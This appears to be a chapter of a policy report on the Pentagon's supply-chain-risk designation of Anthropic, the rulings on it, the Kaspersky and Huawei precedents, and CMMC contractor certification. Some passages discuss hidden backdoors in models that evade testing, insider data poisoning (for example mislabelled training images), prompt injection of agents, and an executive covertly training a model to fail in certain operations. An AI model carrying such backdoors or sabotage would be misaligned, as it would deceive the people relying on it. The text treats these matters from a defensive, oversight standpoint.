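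Michael could make this case without mentioning foreigners. Lin's judgment does not discuss Anthropic's foreign staff, so any complaint about them played no visible part in her decision. Foreign ownership was not the obvious problem either, since the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists Google and Amazon's cloud business as the only publicly held companies with 10 per cent or more of Anthropic's stock.

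### Why the California judge rejected the designation

On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation under the 2010 law was unlawful. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not do this. It supplies a fixed copy of each model to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot open, alter or shut down that copy afterwards. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before they approve it.

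The government did not dispute this evidence. Michael had repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. Government lawyers also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no more dangerous than any other "black box" model.

Lin noted that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a fault planted in a new version. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can escape any efficient test, which would have given the Pentagon a better argument, but their proof applies equally to the models it wanted to use instead of Claude. To single out Anthropic, the Pentagon needed a reason to think that Anthropic in particular might plant a fault.

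The Pentagon justified the designation by saying it had lost trust in Anthropic. In the memo, Michael complained of the company's restrictive terms, its questions about the operation and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that none of this made Anthropic an adversary. She read the 2010 law as covering secret acts such as inserting malicious code, not a public disagreement over a contract. She also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

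The Pentagon also broke its own procedures. Hegseth stated that milder measures were unavailable, but his letters to Congress omitted the required account of which ones he had considered. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, whose job was research and engineering, wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

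The Pentagon's other dealings with Anthropic made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and said they were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and journalists reported that the NSA had begun using it.

Some of these facts weaken the Pentagon's case more than others. The Pentagon might distrust a supplier and still need six months to replace it. Another agency might reasonably use Mythos to look for software flaws while commanders avoided Claude in combat. The email is the most damaging, because signing a contract would not make a real saboteur safe.

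Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means, a right Anthropic had never disputed. She also threw out Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company, which the government had stopped defending. Anthropic had estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. In April an industry source said other contractors feared losing work over "past corporate decisions or public stances", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

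A week after the ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). His statement was accurate, though it sounded like defiance, because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force and only the D.C. Circuit could review it.

### Why the appeals court upheld the designation

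The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The outcome depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, took it to mean skilful control, with or without a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic was a risk because it could train Claude to refuse lawful military tasks.

Bot Mutiny quotes his answers to Anthropic's other arguments. He said the absence of a kill switch did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions. Hegseth, he said, could make a "clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude to find a milder solution. He also said the late notice did no harm, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March and Hegseth considered its reply before rejecting it in June.

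Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the 2010 law, but the two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, whereas Katsas found that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. His explanation fits the ultimatum of 24 February, but hers better explains the complaints about the press in Michael's memo.

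Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" refers to deception because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not mean to cover an honest supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's replacement with the same label if that company refused a demand.

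*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, draws a similar conclusion, calling the law a potentially coercive tool in government buying. The concern is reasonable, because software licences commonly limit what a customer may do. The Pentagon must still find that exclusion is necessary, but the court accepted that finding without requiring the Pentagon to show that it had tried anything milder.

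On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The exclusion remains in force while they consider the request. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the judges would probably grant it, noting that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

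### The evidence against Kaspersky and Huawei

The US government has excluded suppliers before without publishing proof of sabotage. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Antivirus software can open almost any file on a computer, and Kaspersky's could send suspicious files back to the company. The department cited links between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could force the company to help intelligence agencies. It argued that Russia could exploit the software whether or not Kaspersky cooperated.

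Kaspersky denied helping any government spy. The department let it respond in writing before agencies had to start removing the software, and Congress passed its own ban that December. The D.C. Circuit upheld that ban in 2018, accepting that it was a precaution rather than a punishment.

The case against Huawei was similar. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying its telecoms equipment and restricted their contractors' use of it. American officials pointed to a Chinese law that requires companies to support intelligence work, and to the access a telecoms supplier can have to its customers' networks. British inspectors found badly written code in Huawei's products but did not blame the Chinese state for it. The United States has not published technical proof that Huawei built a backdoor for Beijing.

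In both cases, the government relied on two verifiable facts: the supplier had access to sensitive systems, and a hostile state had legal power over the supplier. Anthropic also has a kind of access, since it trains each new version of Claude. Training may give it more influence over what Claude does than Kaspersky had over a customer's computer. But Lin's account of the evidence against Anthropic includes no hostile state that could use this influence. The Pentagon relied instead on the company's own objections.

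Congress also named Kaspersky and Huawei in legislation, so those bans did not depend on one official's judgment during a negotiation. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before labelling it a Chinese military company, although the court left the label in place. But a month later, the court accepted that the Pentagon had too little time to hear from Anthropic before designating it.

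### An infiltrated American company

A law that applied only to foreign suppliers would not cover some of the most serious threats. Suppose Chinese intelligence recruits an engineer at an American AI company, and the engineer poisons the training data for a model the Pentagon uses. The company has American owners and a security clearance, and its managers know nothing of the plot. They would probably accept any contract terms the Pentagon proposed.

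Lin's reading of the 2010 law could still cover this case. An adversary can subvert a system through a loyal supplier, and the law does not require the supplier to be foreign. The Pentagon would need some evidence, such as an intercepted message about the engineer or a fault traced to the engineer's work. It might not have to publish that evidence, because the law lets it limit disclosure in some circumstances.

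The outcome is less clear if nobody abroad is involved. If an executive secretly trained a model to fail in certain operations out of personal conviction, a court might not consider that executive an "adversary" under the 2010 law. The 2018 law covers "any person", and secretly making a model fail is the kind of deception that Henderson thought that law was meant to prevent. Under her reading, the 2018 law would therefore cover a saboteur of any nationality but not a supplier that states its objections openly.

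The Pentagon would still need protection against a supplier that openly refuses. It can buy another model, require Claude to pass tests on particular military tasks, or tell contractors not to build Claude into certain systems. As Katsas said, these measures would be slower than a general ban. They would be easier if the Pentagon had a second model ready on its classified networks, and Michael has said the Pentagon will never again depend on a single AI supplier.

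Before the defense secretary publicly labels a supplier a saboteur, someone outside the contract negotiations should assess the evidence. That person should have to identify a danger that the supplier's competitors don't pose. Hegseth's designation of Anthropic would have failed both requirements, but the Kaspersky order would have met at least the second.

A broad definition can also make the Pentagon less safe. Anthropic explained its two restrictions in writing during the negotiations, months before Hegseth's deadline. A foreign agent in Amodei's position would have agreed to "all lawful uses" immediately. If suppliers learn that disclosing a reservation can cost them billions of dollars, some will hide theirs, and the Pentagon may not find out until a model refuses an order.

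## Certifying contractors: the Pentagon's cybersecurity certificate and its new AI security rules

DCSA spent 18 months examining Anthropic before clearing it for Top Secret work. The Pentagon has more than 100,000 other suppliers and cannot study each one for that long. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information. CMMC requires them to prove that their computer systems meet a written standard. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to extend this approach to AI. Seven months later, the Pentagon suspended the part of the programme that would have sent outside assessors to check companies' claims about themselves.

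### What the certificate covers

The Department of War uses CMMC to protect two kinds of information. Federal contract information is non-public information that a company receives or produces under a government contract, such as a delivery schedule. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive, and a law or government policy limits who may handle it. Export-controlled drawings of a missile part are a typical example. At an AI company, CUI might include the aerial pictures the Army supplied to train a vehicle detector. Separate rules cover classified networks, such as the ones Palantir brought Claude onto.

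| Level | Information protected | Requirements | Who assesses, under the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | Usually an outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that the most capable state hackers would want | The same 110 and 24 more | The government, every three years |

The 110 requirements come from a standard called NIST SP 800-171. They include limiting who can log in, installing security updates, keeping records of what users do, locking server rooms and screening staff before they get access. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* explains that contractors already had to meet these requirements before CMMC, which added the duty to prove that they do. A level 2 certificate lasts three years, and the company must affirm every year that it still complies.

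According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), the Pentagon expected 37 per cent of its contractors to need level 2. Nearly all of those would need an outside assessment, and only 2 per cent of all contractors could qualify by assessing themselves. A subcontractor needs a certificate only if it handles the protected information. If a contract requires a certain level, officials must check the bidder's status in a government register and cannot award the contract if that status is missing or too low (Federal Register (2025)).

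### How a score of 104 became minus 142

A company assessed at level 2 starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails to meet, depending on how much harm the gap could do.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Example | Most a company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Only authorised users can log in | 220 |
| 3 | 14 | The company regularly assesses its risks | 42 |
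| 1 | 51 | The system limits failed login attempts | 51 |
| None | 1 | The company has a written security plan | 0 |

The deductions add up to 313, so a company that met none of the requirements would score minus 203. For two of the five-point requirements, on multi-factor logins and encryption, a company loses only three points if it has partly met them. The security plan carries no points because an assessor cannot score a company without one. A plan can still leave out important information, as Microsoft's plan for the Pentagon's cloud did.

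MORSECORP, a defence technology company in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon in January 2021, claiming to have lost only six points. That could mean six minor gaps, or one serious gap and one minor one. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142. A company has to miss at least 56 of the 110 requirements to score that low, even if most of the ones it misses are worth five points each.

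MORSECORP left the 104 in the register until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It had also used another company to host its email for more than four years without making sure that the host met the required standard. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle the case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that knowingly submit false claims for payment. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000.

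LOGZONE, an Alabama company with two Navy contracts, settled after scoring even lower than MORSECORP. In June 2026 it agreed to pay $507,144 after government assessors gave it minus 170, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by Secureframe, which sells compliance software. A company must fail at least 76 requirements to score that low. The two settlements suggest that a company can be badly wrong about its own security for years while it keeps winning contracts, though two cases can't show how often contractors inflate their scores.

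### What an outside assessor adds

An assessor from outside the company reads its records, interviews staff and tests whether the controls work. Such an assessment would probably have exposed a score as inaccurate as MORSECORP's. In 2022 the consultant found that the score was wrong and told MORSECORP, which took 11 months to correct the register. An approved CMMC assessor enters the result in a government database, so the company cannot hide a bad score.

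The company still chooses and pays the assessor, as Microsoft did with Kratos, so an assessor known for strictness may lose business. The assessor also looks only at the systems within the scope of the assessment. Factory machinery, for example, gets little more than a spot check. A second check against the same 110 requirements also cannot reveal a danger that none of them covers.

While the Pentagon relies on self-assessment, fear of the False Claims Act is one of the few things that deter contractors from inflating their scores. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns contractors that an inaccurate score may now be even riskier, because the government has little else to rely on. But the law can be enforced only if someone discovers the inaccuracy, usually a whistleblower or one of the few government assessors.

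### Why the Pentagon stopped the rollout

The first phase of CMMC began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. Outside assessments for level 2 were due to follow a year later and government assessments for level 3 a year after that, with the whole programme in force by November 2028 (Morgan Lewis' *CMMC in Effect* (2026)). On 13 July 2026 Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, suspended the later phases. Contracting officers may now require only self-assessments, and they must remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts when those contracts are next amended. The Pentagon still sends its own assessors to selected companies.

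Davies said more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments, but only about 100 firms were approved to do them. Each firm would have to assess about 333 companies a year, more than one every working day, to cover them all every three years. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the programme needed thousands of assessors.

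The shortage was real, but the November deadline was less abrupt than it seems from Davies's figures. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, had explained in June that the requirement would start to appear in new contracts in November, and that not all contractors would need a certificate by then. Certification was still slow, and by the end of March only 1,074 companies had a level 2 certificate.

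A task force had 60 days to review the programme. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that the task force received over 1,100 responses, more than half of which favoured the pause and some reform. By late October it had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard. In December a Florida assessment firm sued, saying the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). Assessment firms lose business when certification is optional, but it is fair to ask whether a memo can suspend a requirement that took years of rulemaking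 to introduce.

### The AI security rules Congress ordered

None of CMMC's 110 requirements deals specifically with AI models. Congress tried to fill this gap with two sections of the same defence act in which it banned DeepSeek.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide security policy for its own use of AI within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must cover tampering, data leaks, jailbreaks, attacks through suppliers, and model extraction, which includes distillation. It must also cover prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions, which is how CAISI hijacked DeepSeek's agents, and "model serialization attacks", in which a model's file contains malicious code that runs when someone loads it. The section also required the Pentagon to report to Congress by 31 August on how well its existing practices work, including the risks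 from AI that its staff use without permission.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. It requires a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. The framework must protect a model's weights, source code and training data, and the software used to test whether the model is trustworthy. The Pentagon must then write the requirements into its contracts by extending, as far as possible, CMMC and its other existing programmes.

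The most capable AI systems would get the strictest protection, similar to that of the government's national security systems. Congress also told the defence secretary to weigh this protection against the harm of slowing AI development, which gives him considerable discretion over how strict to make the rules.

Section 1513 required a progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that CMMC also began with a provision in the fiscal year 2020 defence act and took effect only in late 2025. At the same pace, AI suppliers would first face the new rules in about 2031.

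All the deadlines in the two sections have passed. Congress did not require the Pentagon to publish the update or the report, so a missed deadline would not necessarily become public. The new AI requirements had apparently not reached contracts by late August, when Secureframe's list of the cybersecurity duties still in force for contractors included nothing specific to AI. The Pentagon had suspended much of CMMC about four weeks after the update was due, which left it unclear what the AI rules would extend.

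An assessor could check some useful AI requirements with existing methods. The rules could require a company to record where each training image came from, have a second person approve every change to the training data, and check the signature on a model's weights each time it loads them. The assessor could ask for last month's records and see whether staff had followed the procedure. A requirement that the model contain no backdoor would be much less useful, because nobody knows how to test for that reliably.

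### What the Army found in its prototype

The Army's new command network shows another gap, between a supplier's own security and the security of what it sells. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril, an American weapons company, a contract worth nearly $100 million to build a prototype of the network, Next Generation Command and Control, which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril's partners included Palantir.

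On 5 September the Army's chief technology officer rated the prototype "very high risk" in an internal memo, warning that an enemy could gain "persistent undetectable access". Reuters reported the memo in October. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of their clearance or need for the information. The system did not record what users did, so the Army could not have traced someone who misused it. The platform was also running several applications from outside companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 weaknesses that nobody had yet assessed.

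Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. That could be true without contradicting the memo, which covered the whole system, including other companies' applications. The Army's chief information officer said the memo had been part of a process for sorting and fixing weaknesses. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems, though outsiders mostly can't verify this.

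The Army's reviewers succeeded in finding these faults before soldiers depended on the network, and it would be unfair to judge the finished version by an early prototype. CMMC, however, assesses the systems where a company keeps the government's information, not the software it sells. Controlling access and recording what users do are among the most basic of its 110 requirements, but a supplier could meet both on its office network, earn a certificate and still deliver a product that did neither.

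### What a certificate can show

A valid level 2 certificate from an outside assessor is good evidence that a company had most or all of the 110 controls when it was assessed. A company with a score of 88 can get a conditional certificate, but it must fix the remaining gaps within 180 days. These gaps must be minor, apart from a limited exception for encryption.

The controls mainly keep information confidential, as NIST intended, so they guard against the theft of secrets much better than against changes to a model's behaviour. If an engineer with an ordinary login added 300 mislabelled examples of launchers to a detector's training data, the access controls would let the engineer in and the antivirus software would find no virus. The company's logs might record the change, but someone would have to suspect it before looking. A certificate also doesn't protect against a supplier withdrawing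 its product.

One requirement, worth three points, is to screen people before they get access to CUI. The North Korean workers who used real Americans' identities might have passed such a check. Another requirement is to train staff to recognise signs of an insider threat, which could prompt a colleague to report someone like Linwei Ding. A contractor can meet both requirements and still employ someone who is disloyal.

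A certificate is also a poor guide to a system that has changed since it was assessed. Under CMMC, a significant change to a company's systems can require a new assessment, but the company usually makes the first judgment about whether a change is significant. An AI supplier might replace its model several times before a three-year certificate expires. Installing new weights on the same servers would probably not count as a significant change to the network, although it could change everything the customer sees.

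Davies made a similar point about CMMC in September, telling a conference that "compliance doesn't equal security" and calling CMMC a "point-in-time check". She is right, but this is a weak argument for replacing outside assessments with self-assessments, which are also point-in-time checks and are done by people with more reason to be generous.

Basic controls are still worth having, because most attackers use ordinary methods. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that multi-factor logins made business accounts more than 99 per cent less likely to be taken over. According to the British government, companies that have adopted the five basic controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance than other companies. Careful companies are more likely to adopt the controls, so the controls probably don't account for the whole difference. Intelligence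 services also use easy methods when they work. The Iranian hackers who went after cameras in Israel and the Gulf, for example, tried to exploit flaws that the manufacturers had already fixed.

### Monitoring, attack exercises and incident reports

Davies wants checks to be "continuous". In continuous monitoring, software regularly tests a company's systems for missing updates, weak settings and unusual activity, and sends alerts about any it finds. This could reveal within hours that someone had switched off multi-factor logins, whereas an assessor might not return for three years. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to evaluate commercial products that continuously monitor AI systems. Monitoring could also detect an unexpected change to a file of model weights.

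The alerts are useless unless someone has time to read them, and finding that time is already a problem in the continuous vetting of cleared staff. A company that monitored thousands of contractors for the Pentagon would also have a list of those with unfixed weaknesses. A foreign intelligence service would want that list for the same reason that Salt Typhoon wanted lists of wiretap targets.

In an attack exercise, the customer hires a "red team" to try to break into a system as an enemy would. An assessor can confirm that a company has a firewall, a login system and an alarm, but a red team can find a way past all three. The Pentagon could have the team try to slip a few hundred mislabelled pictures into a copy of an AI supplier's training data, kept separate from the real product, and see whether anyone noticed. This would test the company's defences against data poisoning far more directly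 than reading its policies.

Skilled red teams are scarce and expensive, so the Pentagon could use them on only a small share of its suppliers. A team that fails to get in may simply have run out of time. But Congress evidently values the exercises. Section 1507 of the same defence act bars the defence secretary from eliminating certain military red teams without first giving Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service.

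Defence contractors must report a cyber incident affecting protected information within 72 hours, and the pause in CMMC did not change this. Prompt reports let the Pentagon warn other suppliers about the same attacker and decide whether a design is still secret. In August 2026 IEH, which makes connectors used in Patriot and other missile systems, found that a phishing attack had given someone access to an employee's mailbox containing engineering documents. IEH disclosed the breach to investors three days later, saying it had found no evidence that the attacker had copied anything.

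Reports come too late to prevent the first theft, and a company can report only what it has detected. Google took a year and a half to discover Ding's theft. Data poisoning is even harder to detect, because a mislabelled picture looks like a clerical error. The Pentagon could also require AI suppliers to report unexplained changes to training data, weights or a model's behaviour, even without signs of a break-in.

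For a company whose model helps choose targets, the best use of money would probably be to have an outsider assess its basic controls, sign the model's weights, and run an attack exercise before each major new version. Continuous monitoring would also make sense if the company has staff to follow up the alerts. A firm that only makes brackets for the Army's lorries does not need all of these measures.

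### The burden on small firms

Small firms have good reason to complain about the cost. The Small Business Administration put it at about $593,800 for a firm that needs outside certification and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. A large contractor can spread this over billions of dollars in sales, but for a company with ten engineers the cost might exceed what the contract would earn. In March 2026 GAO warned that the standards could force some small businesses out of defence work. This would also be a security problem, because the Pentagon would have fewer alternatives when a supplier failed or withdrew.

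If the two estimates are comparable, suspending outside assessments saves a small firm about $205,000, roughly a third of the total. The rest is the cost of the self-assessment, which the firm must still do. Some firms will not save even that much, because large contractors can set their own terms. In April, the missile division of L3Harris told its suppliers to prove by 30 July that they were certified where the Pentagon's contract required it. The Pentagon's July memo does not stop a contractor from demanding certification for its own reasons.

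A Senate proposal would give small firms grants of up to $100,000 each for level 2 assessments, with a total limit of $50 million. That would fund 500 full grants in an industry with more than 120,000 small businesses. The bill containing the proposal stalled in July.

The Pentagon could save many firms more money by labelling its information properly. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy called uncertainty over what counts as CUI the "most frequently cited concern" of small businesses. When a document's status is unclear, a large contractor may require level 2 of every subcontractor, including some that will never see anything sensitive. Clearer labels would spare those firms the expense without exposing sensitive information. A small firm that does need CUI could also work on it inside a larger contractor's secure system instead of building its own.

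Random government checks could also reduce the number of outside assessments, but they would have to be frequent. If assessors visited one company in 20 each year, a firm with a false score would have about a 14 per cent chance of a visit within three years. With a penalty the size of MORSECORP's, the expected cost of lying would be about $656,000, more than the cost of an honest self-assessment. With LOGZONE's penalty, it would be only about $72,000. Visiting one in 20 of 100,000 companies would also require 5,000 visits a year.

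The Pentagon should send the available assessors first to the suppliers whose failure would do the most harm. Size is a bad way to choose them, because a start-up with a dozen employees may write the software a drone uses to identify objects. If such a company cannot afford the assessment, the Pentagon should pay for it as part of the price of the software.
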